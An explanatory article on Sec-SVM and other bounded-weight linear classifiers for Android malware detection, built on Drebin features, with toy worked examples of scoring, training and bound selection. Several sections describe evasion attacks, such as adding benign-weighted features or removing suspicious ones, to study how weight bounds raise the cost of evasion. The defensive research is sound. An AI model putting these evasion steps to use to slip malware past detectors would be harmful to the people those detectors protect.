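# Bounded-weight linear classifiers for Android malware detection

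## How does a linear detector score an Android app, and what does evading it mean?

Static malware detectors examine an app's files without running it. Some Android ones are linear classifiers. Training assigns a number, called a weight, to each property an app may have, such as a permission it requests or a system function its code calls. The detector adds up the weights of the properties it finds and labels the app as malware if the total is high.

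Such detectors are fast, and an analyst can see which properties produced a verdict. But training tends to put much of the weight on a few properties, so an attacker can lower the total by changing only those. Bounded-weight classifiers limit every weight, which forces the attacker to change more properties. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) developed the best known of them, Sec-SVM, as a hardened version of the Drebin detector. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) introduced that earlier detector, which was designed to run on the phone itself.

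### What Drebin extracts from an app

An Android app comes as an archive file called an APK, and Drebin reads two of the files inside it. The first, the manifest, declares the app's components (its screens, background services and other entry points), the permissions and hardware it needs, and its intent filters, which specify the kinds of message its components respond to, according to Android Developers' *Application fundamentals*. The second, classes.dex, holds the compiled code, or bytecode. Arp and colleagues took four sets of text strings from each file.

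| Feature set | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | Manifest | android.hardware.telephony |
| Requested permissions | Manifest | SEND_SMS |
| App components | Manifest | A service name that several variants of the DroidKungFu malware share |
| Filtered intents | Manifest | BOOT_COMPLETED, a message sent after the phone restarts |
| Restricted API calls | Bytecode | sendTextMessage() |
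| Used permissions | Bytecode | SEND_SMS, if the app requests it and its code needs it |
| Suspicious API calls | Bytecode | getSubscriberId() |
| Network addresses | Bytecode | The hostname of the server to which the GoldDream trojan sends data |

An API call here is a call from the app's code to a function that Android provides. Restricted calls require a permission. Suspicious calls give access to sensitive data or resources and often appear in malware. The sets overlap. For example, a single call to sendTextMessage() counts as both restricted and suspicious, and it also makes SEND_SMS a used permission if the manifest requests it.

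Every distinct string becomes one feature. A prefix marks the set it came from, so SEND_SMS as a requested permission and as a used permission are separate features. The app becomes a vector x with one position per feature, set to 1 if the app has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The vector doesn't record how often a call occurs or which part of the code makes it.

The feature vector is very long, and nearly all its entries are zero. Arp and colleagues had roughly 545,000 features. Demontis and colleagues found more than a million and kept the 10,000 whose frequencies differed most between malware and benign apps, with no significant loss of accuracy. Strings outside the chosen list don't affect the score, and these can be most of an app's strings. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) studied a large set of Google Play apps and found that a list of 10,000 features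 contained a median of 28% of an app's strings, even for apps from the same year as the training data.

This representation was still the field's de facto standard in 2026, according to *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), and Herzog and colleagues report that more detectors are built on it than on any other Android feature extractor. The details vary between papers. The extractor that Herzog and colleagues describe emits nine categories of string instead of eight, and *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark for studying how detectors age, filters about 500,000 Drebin-style features down to 2,390. *Don't Trust Us* (2026) keeps both the features and the linear classifier, partly because Drebin is already such a common baseline.

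### From vector to verdict

The score of an app is

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where w is the list of weights, d is the number of features and b is the bias, a constant that training also sets. A score of zero or above means malware. Since every x is 0 or 1, the multiplication only selects the weights of the features present. Arp and colleagues wrote the rule without a bias and compared the sum with a threshold t, which comes to the same thing as setting b to −t.

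This example uses a toy detector with five features and a bias of −0.7. The numbers are invented, but a weight of this size for SEND_SMS or getSubscriberId() would be plausible in the lists that Arp and colleagues published.

| Feature | Set | Weight | Toy app |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEND_SMS | Requested permission | +0.9 | 1 |
| BOOT_COMPLETED | Filtered intent | +0.4 | 1 |
| getSubscriberId() | Suspicious API call | +0.6 | 1 |
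| MediaPlayer.start() | Restricted API call | −0.8 | 0 |
| VIBRATE | Used permission | −0.3 | 0 |

The app's vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and its score is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 1.2, so the detector classifies it as malware.

Real scores have more terms, but often only a few dominate. SecML's *Android Malware Detection*, a tutorial for a Python security library, uses 12,550 apps from the Drebin dataset, with more than 1.2 million features. It trains a linear detector on about half of the apps and breaks down the scores of two of the others, one malicious and one benign. In the malicious app, a call that reads the name of the network operator accounts for 15% of the total absolute contribution, and SEND_SMS accounts for another 13%. The ten largest contributions add up to 67%, compared with 48% in the benign app. In the benign app, the feature that counts most strongly toward a benign label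 is the permission to make phone calls. A weight reflects what separated the training apps, which may not match what an analyst would find suspicious.

The weights come from a linear support vector machine (SVM). In words, training looks for weights that put each training app on the correct side of zero with some room to spare, while keeping the weights themselves small. In symbols, it minimises

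½ w·w + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

over w and b, where yᵢ is +1 if training app i is malware and −1 if it is benign.

The sum on the right is the hinge loss. A malicious app with a score of 1.2 adds nothing to it. A malicious app with a score of 0.4 is classified correctly but still adds 0.6, because its score is less than 1. A benign app with a score of 0.4 adds 1.4.

The term on the left, half the sum of the squared weights, is meant to stop the classifier from fitting accidents of the training data. One weight of 2 adds 2 to this term, while two weights of 1 add only 1 in total, so an ordinary SVM is already pushed somewhat toward spreading its weight across features. But the term sets no upper limit on any weight. If one feature separates the training apps well enough, the reduction in hinge loss more than offsets the penalty for a large weight. The constant C sets the relative importance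 of the two terms. Demontis and colleagues used C = 1 because they found that the choice made little difference to accuracy until high values led to overfitting.

### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

The default cut-off is zero. A higher cut-off causes fewer false alarms but misses more malware. A detection rate (the share of malware classified as malware) therefore means little without the false positive rate (the share of benign apps classified as malware) at which it was measured. Researchers usually fix the false positive rate, often at 1%, by choosing the cut-off that this share of benign apps exceeds. They then report the share of malware that exceeds the same cut-off. This lets them compare classifiers whose scores are on different scales.

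Arp and colleagues tested Drebin on 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malware samples. They trained it on a random two thirds of the apps, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. Drebin detected 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

Whether a 1% false positive rate is low depends on who runs the detector. Arp and colleagues cite a market survey that found an average of 41 apps on American smartphones in 2012. If all of those apps were benign, the detector would raise about two false alarms for every five phones. They considered that acceptable, although the ten antivirus scanners in their comparison had false positive rates between 0% and 0.3%. An app store that scanned 100,000 benign apps at the 1% rate would have to review 1,000 false alarms.

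### Lowering the score

In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies malware so that a trained classifier scores it as benign, without interfering with the classifier's training. In a linear model, adding a feature with a negative weight or removing one with a positive weight lowers the score by the absolute value of that weight, regardless of what else the attacker changes. If every change counts equally, the attacker can therefore lower the score as much as possible for a given number of changes by ranking the features by absolute weight and working down the list, skipping any change that is impossible or would raise the score. Demontis and colleagues used this procedure to simulate their attacks. It is not always optimal against a non-linear classifier, where the effect of one change can depend on the others.

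In the toy example, SEND_SMS has the largest weight, but suppose the attacker cannot give up that permission. MediaPlayer.start() has the next largest weight in magnitude, and adding it lowers the score from 1.2 to 0.4. Removing getSubscriberId() then lowers the score to −0.2, so the app passes as benign after two changes. An attacker who could only add features would fail here, because adding both MediaPlayer.start() and VIBRATE lowers the score only to 0.1. A detector with thousands of features gives the attacker many more features to choose from.

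Most simulations treat adding features as easier than removing them, because an app works as before if it requests a permission it never uses or contains code that never runs. Removing features can break the functions that make the malware worth distributing. To remove a suspicious call from the bytecode, the attacker must do without it or conceal it, and concealing it can introduce other calls that raise the score. A mistake may also cause Android to shut the app down. Adding features has limits too. Demontis and colleagues point out that if the defender discards code the app never reaches, the attacker must alter code that does run, and each further insertion carries some risk of breaking the program. The case for bounding weights depends on these obstacles, because requiring more changes helps the defender only if changes are difficult or risky.

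Demontis and colleagues allowed no removal of manifest features. This is sensible for permissions, because malware that sends text messages needs permission to send them. It also fits most components, since according to Android Developers, an activity, service or content provider missing from the manifest can never run. For other entries, the rule is a simplification. Code can register a broadcast receiver (a component that responds to system-wide announcements) while the app is running. Most declarations of required hardware are informational, and stores such as Google Play read them but the phone does not. Attackers can also rename some components if they change the code to match.

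Arp and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that adding benign features to malware could lower the score Drebin gives it. They suggested clean training data and frequent retraining as remedies, but did not measure how few added features would be enough to evade detection.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs the weights, or an estimate of them, to rank features by weight. Demontis and colleagues distinguished attackers by how accurately they could estimate the weights.

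An attacker who knows nothing about the detector can submit the malware unchanged or run it through a general-purpose obfuscation tool, which alters the code without targeting particular features. A mimicry attacker knows which features the detector uses and has collected some malware and benign apps, but does not know the learning algorithm. This attacker estimates each weight as the feature's frequency in malware minus its frequency in benign apps. A feature found in 2% of malware and 30% of benign apps gets an estimated weight of −0.28, so it is a good feature to add. A limited-knowledge attacker also knows the learning algorithm and can train a substitute classifier on the collected apps, then use its weights. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's actual weights and bias.

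Demontis and colleagues thought an attacker was unlikely to have perfect knowledge in practice and included it as a worst case. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) assumed it in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* because of Kerckhoffs' principle, the principle from cryptography that a defence should not rely on its design staying secret.

Papers differ in how they label an attacker's knowledge. The "zero-knowledge" attacker of Pierazzi and colleagues still has some idea of what kind of features the detector extracts. In the black-box setting of McFadden and colleagues, the attacker cannot look inside the detector but can submit apps to it and receive verdicts.

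### Changing a vector and changing an app

The attacks described so far change numbers in a vector, and researchers call them feature-space attacks. A problem-space attack modifies the app itself. Turning a feature-space attack into a problem-space attack is hard because feature extraction has no inverse. A vector with the desired zeros and ones may correspond to many apps or to none. Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions for a problem-space attack. The attacker must be able to make the modification automatically, the app must keep its behaviour, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive routine processing such as the removal of dead code.

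Meeting these conditions usually changes features that the attacker did not choose. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. For example, the toy app's author might insert working code that plays a sound to add MediaPlayer.start(), which has a weight of −0.8. If that code also contains a call with a weight of +0.3, the score falls by only 0.5. Side effects can also help the attacker, and in general nobody can calculate them before modifying the app.

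Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can succeed only if some permitted change to the vector would also succeed. A successful change to the vector does not guarantee a successful problem-space attack, which is why Herzog and colleagues regard feature-space results as a theoretical upper bound on what attackers can do. The bound is valid only if the simulated attacker has at least as much freedom as the real one. A simulation that stops after a fixed number of changes, or does not allow the removal of a hardware declaration the phone never reads, can make a detector look safer than it is.

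## Why does limiting each feature's weight make evasion cost more changes?

Suppose that no weight in a linear detector is larger than c in absolute value. Adding or removing one feature then lowers the score by at most c, and K changes lower it by at most K·c. If an app x has the score s, and x′ is a version of it that differs in K features,

f(x′) ≥ s − K·c

The detector labels x′ as benign only if f(x′) is below zero. That requires K·c to be greater than s, so

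K > s / c

If s stays the same, halving c doubles s/c. The inequality holds for every attacker, even one with perfect knowledge, because it does not depend on how the attacker picks the features. It gives the minimum number of changes. The actual number is often higher because the features with the largest weights may already have the value the attacker wants, or the attacker may be unable to change them. If the detector uses a cut-off other than zero, s is the distance from the score to that cut-off.

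K counts features, not edits to the app. A single call to sendTextMessage() can account for three Drebin features, so removing that call can lower the score by up to 3c.

Demontis and colleagues reported the largest absolute weight in three detectors, averaged over ten runs on the Drebin data. They compared an ordinary SVM, Sec-SVM and MCS-SVM, which averages many SVMs trained on random subsets of apps and features. For an app with an invented score of 2.2, the inequality gives these minimums:

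| Detector | Average largest weight | s/c at a score of 2.2 | Minimum number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | about 2.5 | 0.88 | 1 |
| MCS-SVM | about 1 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.5 | 4.4 | 5 |

### The score matters as much as the weight

The table assumes that all three detectors give the app the same score. But a malware score is a sum of weights, so limiting the weights tends to lower the score too.

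Simply capping the weights of the toy detector from the previous section does not increase the minimum number of changes needed to evade it. The detector gave the malicious app a score of 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 1.2. If the defender cuts every weight to at most 0.5 in absolute value, the score drops to 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.7. The ratio s/c rises only from 1.2/0.9, or about 1.3, to 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so the minimum is still two changes. The attack from the previous section, adding MediaPlayer.start() and removing getSubscriberId(), still works and brings the score to −0.3.

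The largest weight matters only relative to the score, as rescaling shows. Dividing all the weights and the bias by five changes no classifications, because every score keeps its sign. An SVM whose largest weight was 2.5 now has a largest weight of 0.5, the same as Sec-SVM. But the score of 2.2 also falls to 0.44, so one change may still be enough to evade detection.

A weight bound therefore helps only if training makes up the lost score with other features. Suppose the defender retrains the toy detector with a limit of 0.5, and training gives five more of the app's features a weight of +0.1 each. The score returns to 1.2, s/c rises to 2.4, and the attacker needs at least three changes. The two earlier changes plus adding VIBRATE, which has a weight of −0.3, bring the score to −0.1. Recovering the score this way depends on the app having further properties that point to malware. Dekel, Shamir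 and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, describe such redundancy as a prerequisite for their own method, which also limits the weights.

The hinge loss pushes training to recover the score because it penalises malicious training apps that score below 1. Dividing all the weights and the bias by five would lower a malicious app's score from 1 to 0.2, adding 0.8 to the loss. The target is 1 with or without weight bounds, so the detectors have roughly the same scale and their largest weights can reasonably be compared. With a limit of 0.5 on each weight, an app that just reaches the target needs more than two changes to evade detection.

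But the hinge loss doesn't guarantee that an app will reach the target. Tight bounds may keep some malware in the training set below 1, and malware outside the training set can have any score. Raising a malware score above 1 doesn't reduce the loss further, either. For some apps, a tighter bound can lower s by a larger proportion than c, which makes evasion easier. If s falls below zero, the attacker doesn't need to change anything. The largest weights in the table are therefore encouraging evidence for Sec-SVM, but only attacks on the trained detectors can show how many changes it takes to evade it.

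### The sensitivity bound

Demontis and colleagues put the argument in terms of sensitivity, the fall in the score per unit of change to the feature vector:

Δf = (f(x) − f(x′)) / ‖x − x′‖

They assume that the absolute weights add up to 1, that every feature lies between 0 and 1, and that the distance ‖x − x′‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between the features. For yes/no features, this distance is just K, the number of changes. If |w₍₁₎| is the largest absolute weight, |w₍₂₎| the next largest and so on, then

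Δf ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ |w₍₁₎|

The average drop in the classifier's score per change is at most the average of the K largest absolute weights, which is at most the largest absolute weight.

The inequality would hold even if the weights did not add up to 1. Fixing their total prevents the largest weight from being reduced just by scaling down all the weights, so it can shrink only if other weights grow. The largest weight lies between 1/d, when all d weights are equal in size, and 1, when a single feature has all the weight. The bound does not take the app's score into account, so it limits how much each change can lower the score but not how far the score must fall for the app to evade detection.

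The average in the middle of the inequality also gives a sharper minimum than s/c, because the K largest weights must add up to more than s. Suppose a detector has one weight of 2.5 and all its other weights are 0.4 in absolute value. For an app with a score of 5, s/c is 2, so the simple inequality requires only three changes. But the attacker needs at least eight, because each change after the first lowers the score by only 0.4. For a detector with equal weights, the two calculations agree. Comparing detectors only by their largest weight can therefore make one with uneven weights look weaker than it is.

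### Earlier attempts to spread the weight

The idea came from work on spam filters and image recognition. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained classifiers on the assumption that an adversary would delete the K most damaging features, at most, from each sample. Their method, FDROP, minimises the hinge loss after these deletions, plus the usual penalty on squared weights. It doesn't limit individual weights, but a classifier that relies on one feature incurs a high loss when the adversary deletes it, so training favours classifiers that also use others.

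In a synthetic test with 20 features, one feature had much more influence on the correct label than any other. As Globerson and Roweis deleted it from a growing share of the test samples, the SVM's error rate rose while FDROP's stayed roughly constant. FDROP also did better on handwritten digits and two sets of emails, although the deletions in the digit tests were random and therefore milder than the attack it was trained to withstand. On emails from one author's mailbox, FDROP kept its advantage up to about 20 deleted terms out of 185. Beyond that, both methods did no better than giving every email the more common label.

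FDROP is poorly suited to Android malware because it models deletions, while the easy changes to an Android app are additions. Its number of variables is also proportional to the number of samples times the number of features. Globerson and Roweis considered it practical for about a thousand of each, far fewer than the 30,000 training apps and 10,000 features that Demontis and colleagues later used.

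Dekel and colleagues introduced an explicit limit on the largest absolute weight. Their adversary knows the classifier and can delete or corrupt a different set of features in each sample. Every feature has an importance value, and the total value of the affected features cannot exceed a fixed amount. They pointed out that an ordinary SVM can give one feature a large weight and compensate with small weights elsewhere. In the extreme case where one feature always equals the correct label, the SVM is likely to put most of its weight on that feature. A limit on each weight forces the classifier to spread its weight over more features. The running time of their main algorithm grows with the square of the number of features, so they also developed a faster but slightly less accurate one.

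Demontis and colleagues somewhat overstated their novelty in 2017 when they wrote that nobody in adversarial machine learning had previously pointed out that penalising the largest weight can improve security. Dekel and colleagues had done much the same thing eight years earlier, with an adversary in mind. Demontis and colleagues did contribute the short sensitivity argument, a simple training method that scales to large datasets, and bounds that can vary by feature.

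### Evenness and MCS-SVM

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, presented another route at a conference on email and spam. They recommended distributing the weights more evenly so that an attacker would have to change more features. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, considered this approach heuristic, because it was unclear under what conditions it would work best. They measured evenness as

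E = (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) / (d · largest absolute weight)

E is 1 if all the weights are equal in size and 1/d if only one is nonzero. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change E.

In *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) examined whether averaging classifiers could produce more even weights. They tested two standard techniques on spam filters: bagging, which trains each classifier on a random sample of the training data, and the random subspace method, which gives each one a random subset of the features. MCS-SVM combines the two. Demontis and colleagues trained 50 linear SVMs, each on 80% of the training apps and 50% of the features, and averaged their scores. Averaging linear scores is the same as averaging the weights and biases, so the result is a single linear classifier that takes no longer to run than an ordinary SVM.

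A made-up example shows why this evens out the weights. Suppose feature A gets a weight of 2.0 in every SVM that includes it. Feature B carries similar information and gets 0.2 when A is included but 1.2 when it isn't. If each SVM is trained on a random half of the features, about a quarter of them include both A and B, a quarter only A, a quarter only B, and a quarter neither. Averaged over all the SVMs, A's weight is 1.0 and B's is 0.35. A's weight is then about three times B's, compared with ten times in an SVM trained on both. Unlike Sec-SVM, this procedure has no setting that fixes the largest weight in advance.

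More even weights don't always make a detector harder to evade. Cutting the toy detector's weights to 0.5 raises its evenness from 0.67 to 0.88, yet the attacker still needs only two changes. The minimum number of changes depends on the app's score, which evenness doesn't take into account because it only compares the largest weight with the others.

The published weights are consistent with a similar gap between evenness and the largest weight. Demontis and colleagues listed the features that their simulated attacks changed most often, with each feature's share of the total absolute weight. The largest share in the list is 0.25% for the SVM, 0.19% for MCS-SVM and 0.04% for Sec-SVM. With 10,000 features, evenness is therefore at most about 0.04, 0.05 and 0.25, respectively. Sec-SVM probably has by far the most even weights. MCS-SVM may be only slightly more even than the ordinary SVM, although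 its largest weight is less than half as large as the SVM's.

Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, looked for a better indicator of robustness. They compared five kinds of classifier on two collections of apps, and measured how evenly various explanation methods spread responsibility for a verdict across features. The simplest method uses the gradient, which for a linear classifier is just its list of weights. The gradient's evenness did not reliably indicate robustness against added features. Evenness was strongly correlated with robustness when they multiplied the gradient by the app's feature values, which leaves only the weights of features the app has. This fits the redundancy argument that a bound helps if the app's own score comes from many features.

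### Penalising the largest weight as protection against noise

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, arrived at a penalty on the largest weight as one case of a general theorem. They considered an adversary who disturbs the training samples, and looked for the weights and bias that give the lowest total hinge loss under the worst possible disturbance. The adversary has a budget B for the whole training set, so the sizes of the disturbances to all the samples cannot add up to more than B. If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, this problem is equivalent to minimising

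B · ‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

on the undisturbed data. What ‖w‖ stands for depends on how one measures a disturbance. If its size is the sum of the absolute changes to the features, ‖w‖ is the largest absolute weight. If its size is the ordinary straight-line distance, ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An ordinary SVM penalises the square of this quantity, which comes to the same thing with a suitable choice of C.

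For any fixed weights, changing a feature by one unit raises the total hinge loss by at most the largest absolute weight, so the adversary's whole budget B can raise it by at most B times that weight. The adversary can achieve this maximum because the data are not separable, which means that at least one sample is on the wrong side of the boundary. Any further change in the wrong direction adds fully to that sample's loss, so the adversary uses the entire budget on its feature with the largest absolute weight.

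Demontis and colleagues cite this result in support of Sec-SVM. An evasion attack changes a few features completely and leaves the rest alone, so it is natural to measure the attack by the sum of absolute changes and to penalise the largest weight. Limiting the weights has essentially the same effect as penalising the largest one, at least if the limit is the same for positive and negative weights. The correspondence is looser for the Sec-SVM that Demontis and colleagues trained, which allowed larger positive weights than negative ones, whereas Xu and colleagues assume that the adversary can disturb a sample equally well in opposite directions.

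A bigger difference is that the theorem's adversary has one budget for all the training apps, while real malware authors don't share a budget. With B = 10 and 30,000 training apps, the adversary could change ten features of one app, or one feature in each of ten apps, and would then have no budget left for the others. Xu and colleagues avoided giving each sample its own budget because they considered the resulting penalty far too cautious. In this example, it could be up to 30,000 times as large. Their adversary can also disturb benign samples and push a yes/no feature beyond 0 or 1, neither of which happens when an attacker modifies malware.

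The theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer small maximum weights in training, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular app will withstand a given number of changes. The inequality K > s/c does guarantee this for an app whose score is known. Globerson and Roweis's model is closer to evasion in this respect, since it gives the adversary a separate allowance for every sample.

### Sparse weights and secure weights

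Penalising the sum of the absolute weights during training produces a sparse classifier, in which most weights are zero. This suits a phone because the detector needs less memory and time, and an analyst has fewer weights to read. But an attacker can undo most of the score by changing the few features that matter. Bounding each weight instead spreads the score across more features. As the limits tighten, more weights reach the upper or lower limit, and features that an ordinary SVM would have nearly ignored affect the score more.

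Sec-SVM is noticeably harder to interpret than the ordinary SVM. The call getDisplayMessageBody(), which reads the text of an SMS, had 0.25% of the total absolute weight in the ordinary SVM and less than 0.02% in Sec-SVM. If all 10,000 features had equal weight, each would have 0.01%. Demontis and colleagues note that Sec-SVM gives almost all features the same absolute weight, so an analyst can learn little about what the detector has learned from a list of its heaviest features. An app's features still determine its score, but each explains less of it.

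Demontis, Russu and colleagues tried to find a compromise by penalising a mixture of the two quantities:

(1 − ρ) · (sum of absolute weights) + ρ · (largest absolute weight)

The closer ρ is to 1, the more the penalty favours security over sparsity. They called it the octagonal regulariser, after its shape in two dimensions, and compared it with other penalties on spam (200 features) and malicious PDF files (114 features). For each dataset they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, used half for training and half for testing, and repeated this five times. The SVM that penalised only its largest weight best withstood attacks on a few features. The octagonal version was reasonably secure with much sparser weights. The result shows that a compromise is possible, but these problems are small compared with Drebin, and the experiment doesn't measure how much security an Android detector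 would lose.

The advantage of a small maximum weight also depends on the attack being sparse, meaning that it changes few features. Using an image of a handwritten digit, Demontis, Russu and colleagues compared an attack that changes a few pixels a lot with one that changes many pixels slightly. Penalising the largest weight helped against the sparse attack, but the ordinary SVM was more secure against the other. Android features are either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change a feature slightly.

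### When attackers can only add features

The lower bound limits how far an added feature can reduce the score, and the upper bound does the same for a removed one. If the upper bound is u and the lower bound is −v, an attacker who removes R features and adds A features needs

R·u + A·v > s

An attacker who can only add features needs A > s/v. If the toy app has a score of 1.2 and no weight is below −0.2, the attacker must add at least seven features. The upper bound doesn't appear in this calculation, but it affects s. Large positive weights don't help this attacker and can make evasion harder, because they raise the score that the additions have to cancel. A tight upper bound may therefore reduce that protection. The same applies to the manifest features that Demontis and colleagues did not allow their attacker to remove.

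Evenness does not reflect this distinction because it is calculated the same way for positive and negative weights. In the PDF experiment, where the attacker could add content but not remove it, Demontis, Russu and colleagues found that the octagonal SVM was more secure than the ordinary SVM even though its weights were less even. They concluded that a measure of security should account for which changes an attacker can make.

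In the Sec-SVM for Android, the limit on negative weights was tighter than the limit on positive ones. When the simulated attacker could both add and remove features, its most frequent changes were removals, whereas against the ordinary SVM they were mostly additions. This helps the defender, since removing features from a working app is usually harder than adding them.

With a lower bound of zero, no weight is negative, so adding permissions, components or calls cannot lower an app's score. To get malware that the detector already recognises below the cut-off, the attacker has to remove or conceal something. However, the bound also prevents any feature from counting as evidence that an app is benign. Only the bias can offset the positive weights, and it is the same for every app, so a large benign app with many mildly suspicious features may score as high as malware.

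## How is Sec-SVM trained, and how are its weight bounds chosen?

Sec-SVM minimises the same sum as an ordinary SVM, but every weight must stay within its bounds. Demontis and colleagues wrote the problem as

minimise ½ w·w + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

over w and b, subject to

lbₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ ubₖ for every feature k

where lbₖ and ubₖ are the lower and upper bounds on the weight of feature k. The bias has no bounds. If the ordinary SVM's weights already lie within the bounds, Sec-SVM gives the same classifier.

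The bounds leave the problem convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. The squared weights form a bowl-shaped function, and each app's hinge loss is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line. These functions are all convex, so their sum is too. The bounds confine the weights to a box, and the straight line between any two points in the box stays inside it. From any weights that are not optimal, a straight path to the optimum therefore stays within the bounds and lowers the training objective. The squared term also ensures that only one set of weights is optimal, so two programs that use the same apps, bounds and C should reach the same weights from any starting point unless at least one stops too early.

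A penalty on the largest weight would also have been convex, but Demontis and colleagues preferred bounds because different feature sets may need different limits, depending on how attackers can manipulate them.

### The training algorithm

Demontis and colleagues trained Sec-SVM with a form of stochastic gradient descent. This method uses a random sample of the training apps to estimate which way to move the weights, moves them a little, and repeats. Their version has seven steps:

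1. Start with a random bias and random weights that satisfy the bounds.
2. Draw a sample of training apps and compute the subgradient, the estimated slope of the objective for each weight and for the bias.
3. Choose a step size η.
4. Subtract η times the subgradient from the weights.
5. Clip the weights, which means setting any weight above its upper bound to that bound and any weight below its lower bound to that bound.
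6. Subtract η times the bias's subgradient from the bias, without clipping.
7. Compute the objective. Stop if it has changed by less than a small constant ε, and otherwise return to step 2.

For a sample S, the subgradients are

for the weights: w + C Σ gᵢ xᵢ

for the bias: C Σ gᵢ

where the sums run over the apps in S. The number gᵢ is −1 for a malicious app that scores below 1, +1 for a benign app that scores above −1, and 0 for any other app. The term "subgradient" allows for the kink in the hinge loss, where the slope jumps from one value to another. In this formula, the sum over the sample is not scaled up to the size of the training set. A small sample therefore gives the squared weights more influence than the value of C suggests.

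The step size is

η = γ · 0.5 · 2^(−0.01t) / √n

where t counts the iterations and n is the number of training apps. A line search tries values of γ from 10 to 70 to find a step that reduces the objective. With 30,000 training apps, the first steps are between about 0.03 and 0.2, and for a given γ they halve every 100 iterations. Demontis and colleagues chose these settings in trials on part of the training data so that the algorithm would converge quickly.

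### A clipping step with numbers

Suppose the toy detector is partway through training with an upper bound of 0.5, a lower bound of −0.1, C = 1 and a step size of 0.1. The sample contains only the toy malicious app, which has the first three features. Its score is 0.48 + 0.30 + 0.45 − 0.70 = 0.53. Since this is below 1, the subgradient is the weight minus 1 for each feature the app has and the weight itself for each feature it lacks.

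| | Before | Subgradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEND_SMS | 0.48 | −0.52 | 0.532 | 0.500 |
| BOOT_COMPLETED | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| getSubscriberId() | 0.45 | −0.55 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| MediaPlayer.start() | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.090 | −0.090 |
| VIBRATE | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| Bias | −0.70 | −1.00 | −0.600 | −0.600 |

The score rises to 0.77, which is still below 1, so training will raise the weights again the next time the app is in the sample. The weights of SEND_SMS and getSubscriberId() have reached their limit, but those of BOOT_COMPLETED and any other features of the app can still increase, which recovers some of the score lost to the bounds. The bias can rise too, but that raises the scores of all apps, and training on benign apps in later samples will lower it again.

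### Scoring a pair of bounds

Training finds the best weights for given bounds, but it can't choose the bounds. Tighter bounds only restrict the choice of weights, so they can never reduce the objective, and a search for the lowest value would always favour the loosest bounds. Demontis and colleagues therefore compared candidate settings by

A + λ·S

where A is the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate without an attack, S is a measure of security, and λ sets how much security counts. They defined security as

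S = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_M) / M

where Aₘ is the detection rate after an attacker has changed at most m features in each malicious app. For example, if the detection rate is 90% after one change, 70% after two and 50% after three, S is 70% for M = 3.

The simulated attacker knows each candidate's weights exactly, can add any feature and can remove features that come from the bytecode. The attacks modify only malicious apps set aside for validation. Demontis and colleagues use the attacked apps to help choose the bounds but never to train the classifier, so this is not adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked malware.

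Demontis and colleagues set λ to 0.01 to avoid an unnecessary loss of detection. Since S cannot exceed 1, the security term adds at most 0.01, so a perfectly secure candidate would still score lower than a completely insecure one that detected over one percentage point more malware. For example, if one pair of bounds gives 96% detection and 30% security, and another gives 95.8% and 60%, their totals are 0.963 and 0.964, and the second pair is chosen. If the second pair's detection rate were 95.5%, its total would be 0.961, and the first pair would be chosen.

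### The 2017 settings

Demontis and colleagues used 10,000 features, set C to 1, and gave every feature the same upper and lower bounds. The upper bound could be 0.1, 0.5 or 1 and the lower bound −1, −0.5 or −0.1, which makes nine pairs. They compared the pairs by five-fold cross-validation on the training apps. For each pair, this splits the apps into five parts and trains five classifiers, each tested on a different part after training on the other four, for a total of 45 classifiers.

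The comparison is imprecise because the data contain few malicious apps. Malware makes up 4.4% of the Drebin data, so a training set of 30,000 apps contains about 1,330 malicious ones. With λ at 0.01, a gain of 30 percentage points in security counts as much as 0.3 points of detection, or about four malicious apps across the five test parts. Chance can therefore decide which of two similar pairs of bounds scores higher. The grid is also coarse, with no values between 0.1 and 0.5.

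The chosen upper bound was larger in absolute value than the lower bound. The average largest weight of 0.5 suggests that the usual bounds were 0.5 and −0.1. Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference to their selection procedure without explaining it further, but the simulated attack suggests a likely reason. Most apps lack most of the 10,000 features, so the attacker can add almost any feature with a negative weight. The attacker can exploit a positive weight only by removing a feature the app has, and the 3,010 features from the manifest could not be removed. Tightening the lower bound therefore limits the attacker more than tightening the upper bound by the same amount.

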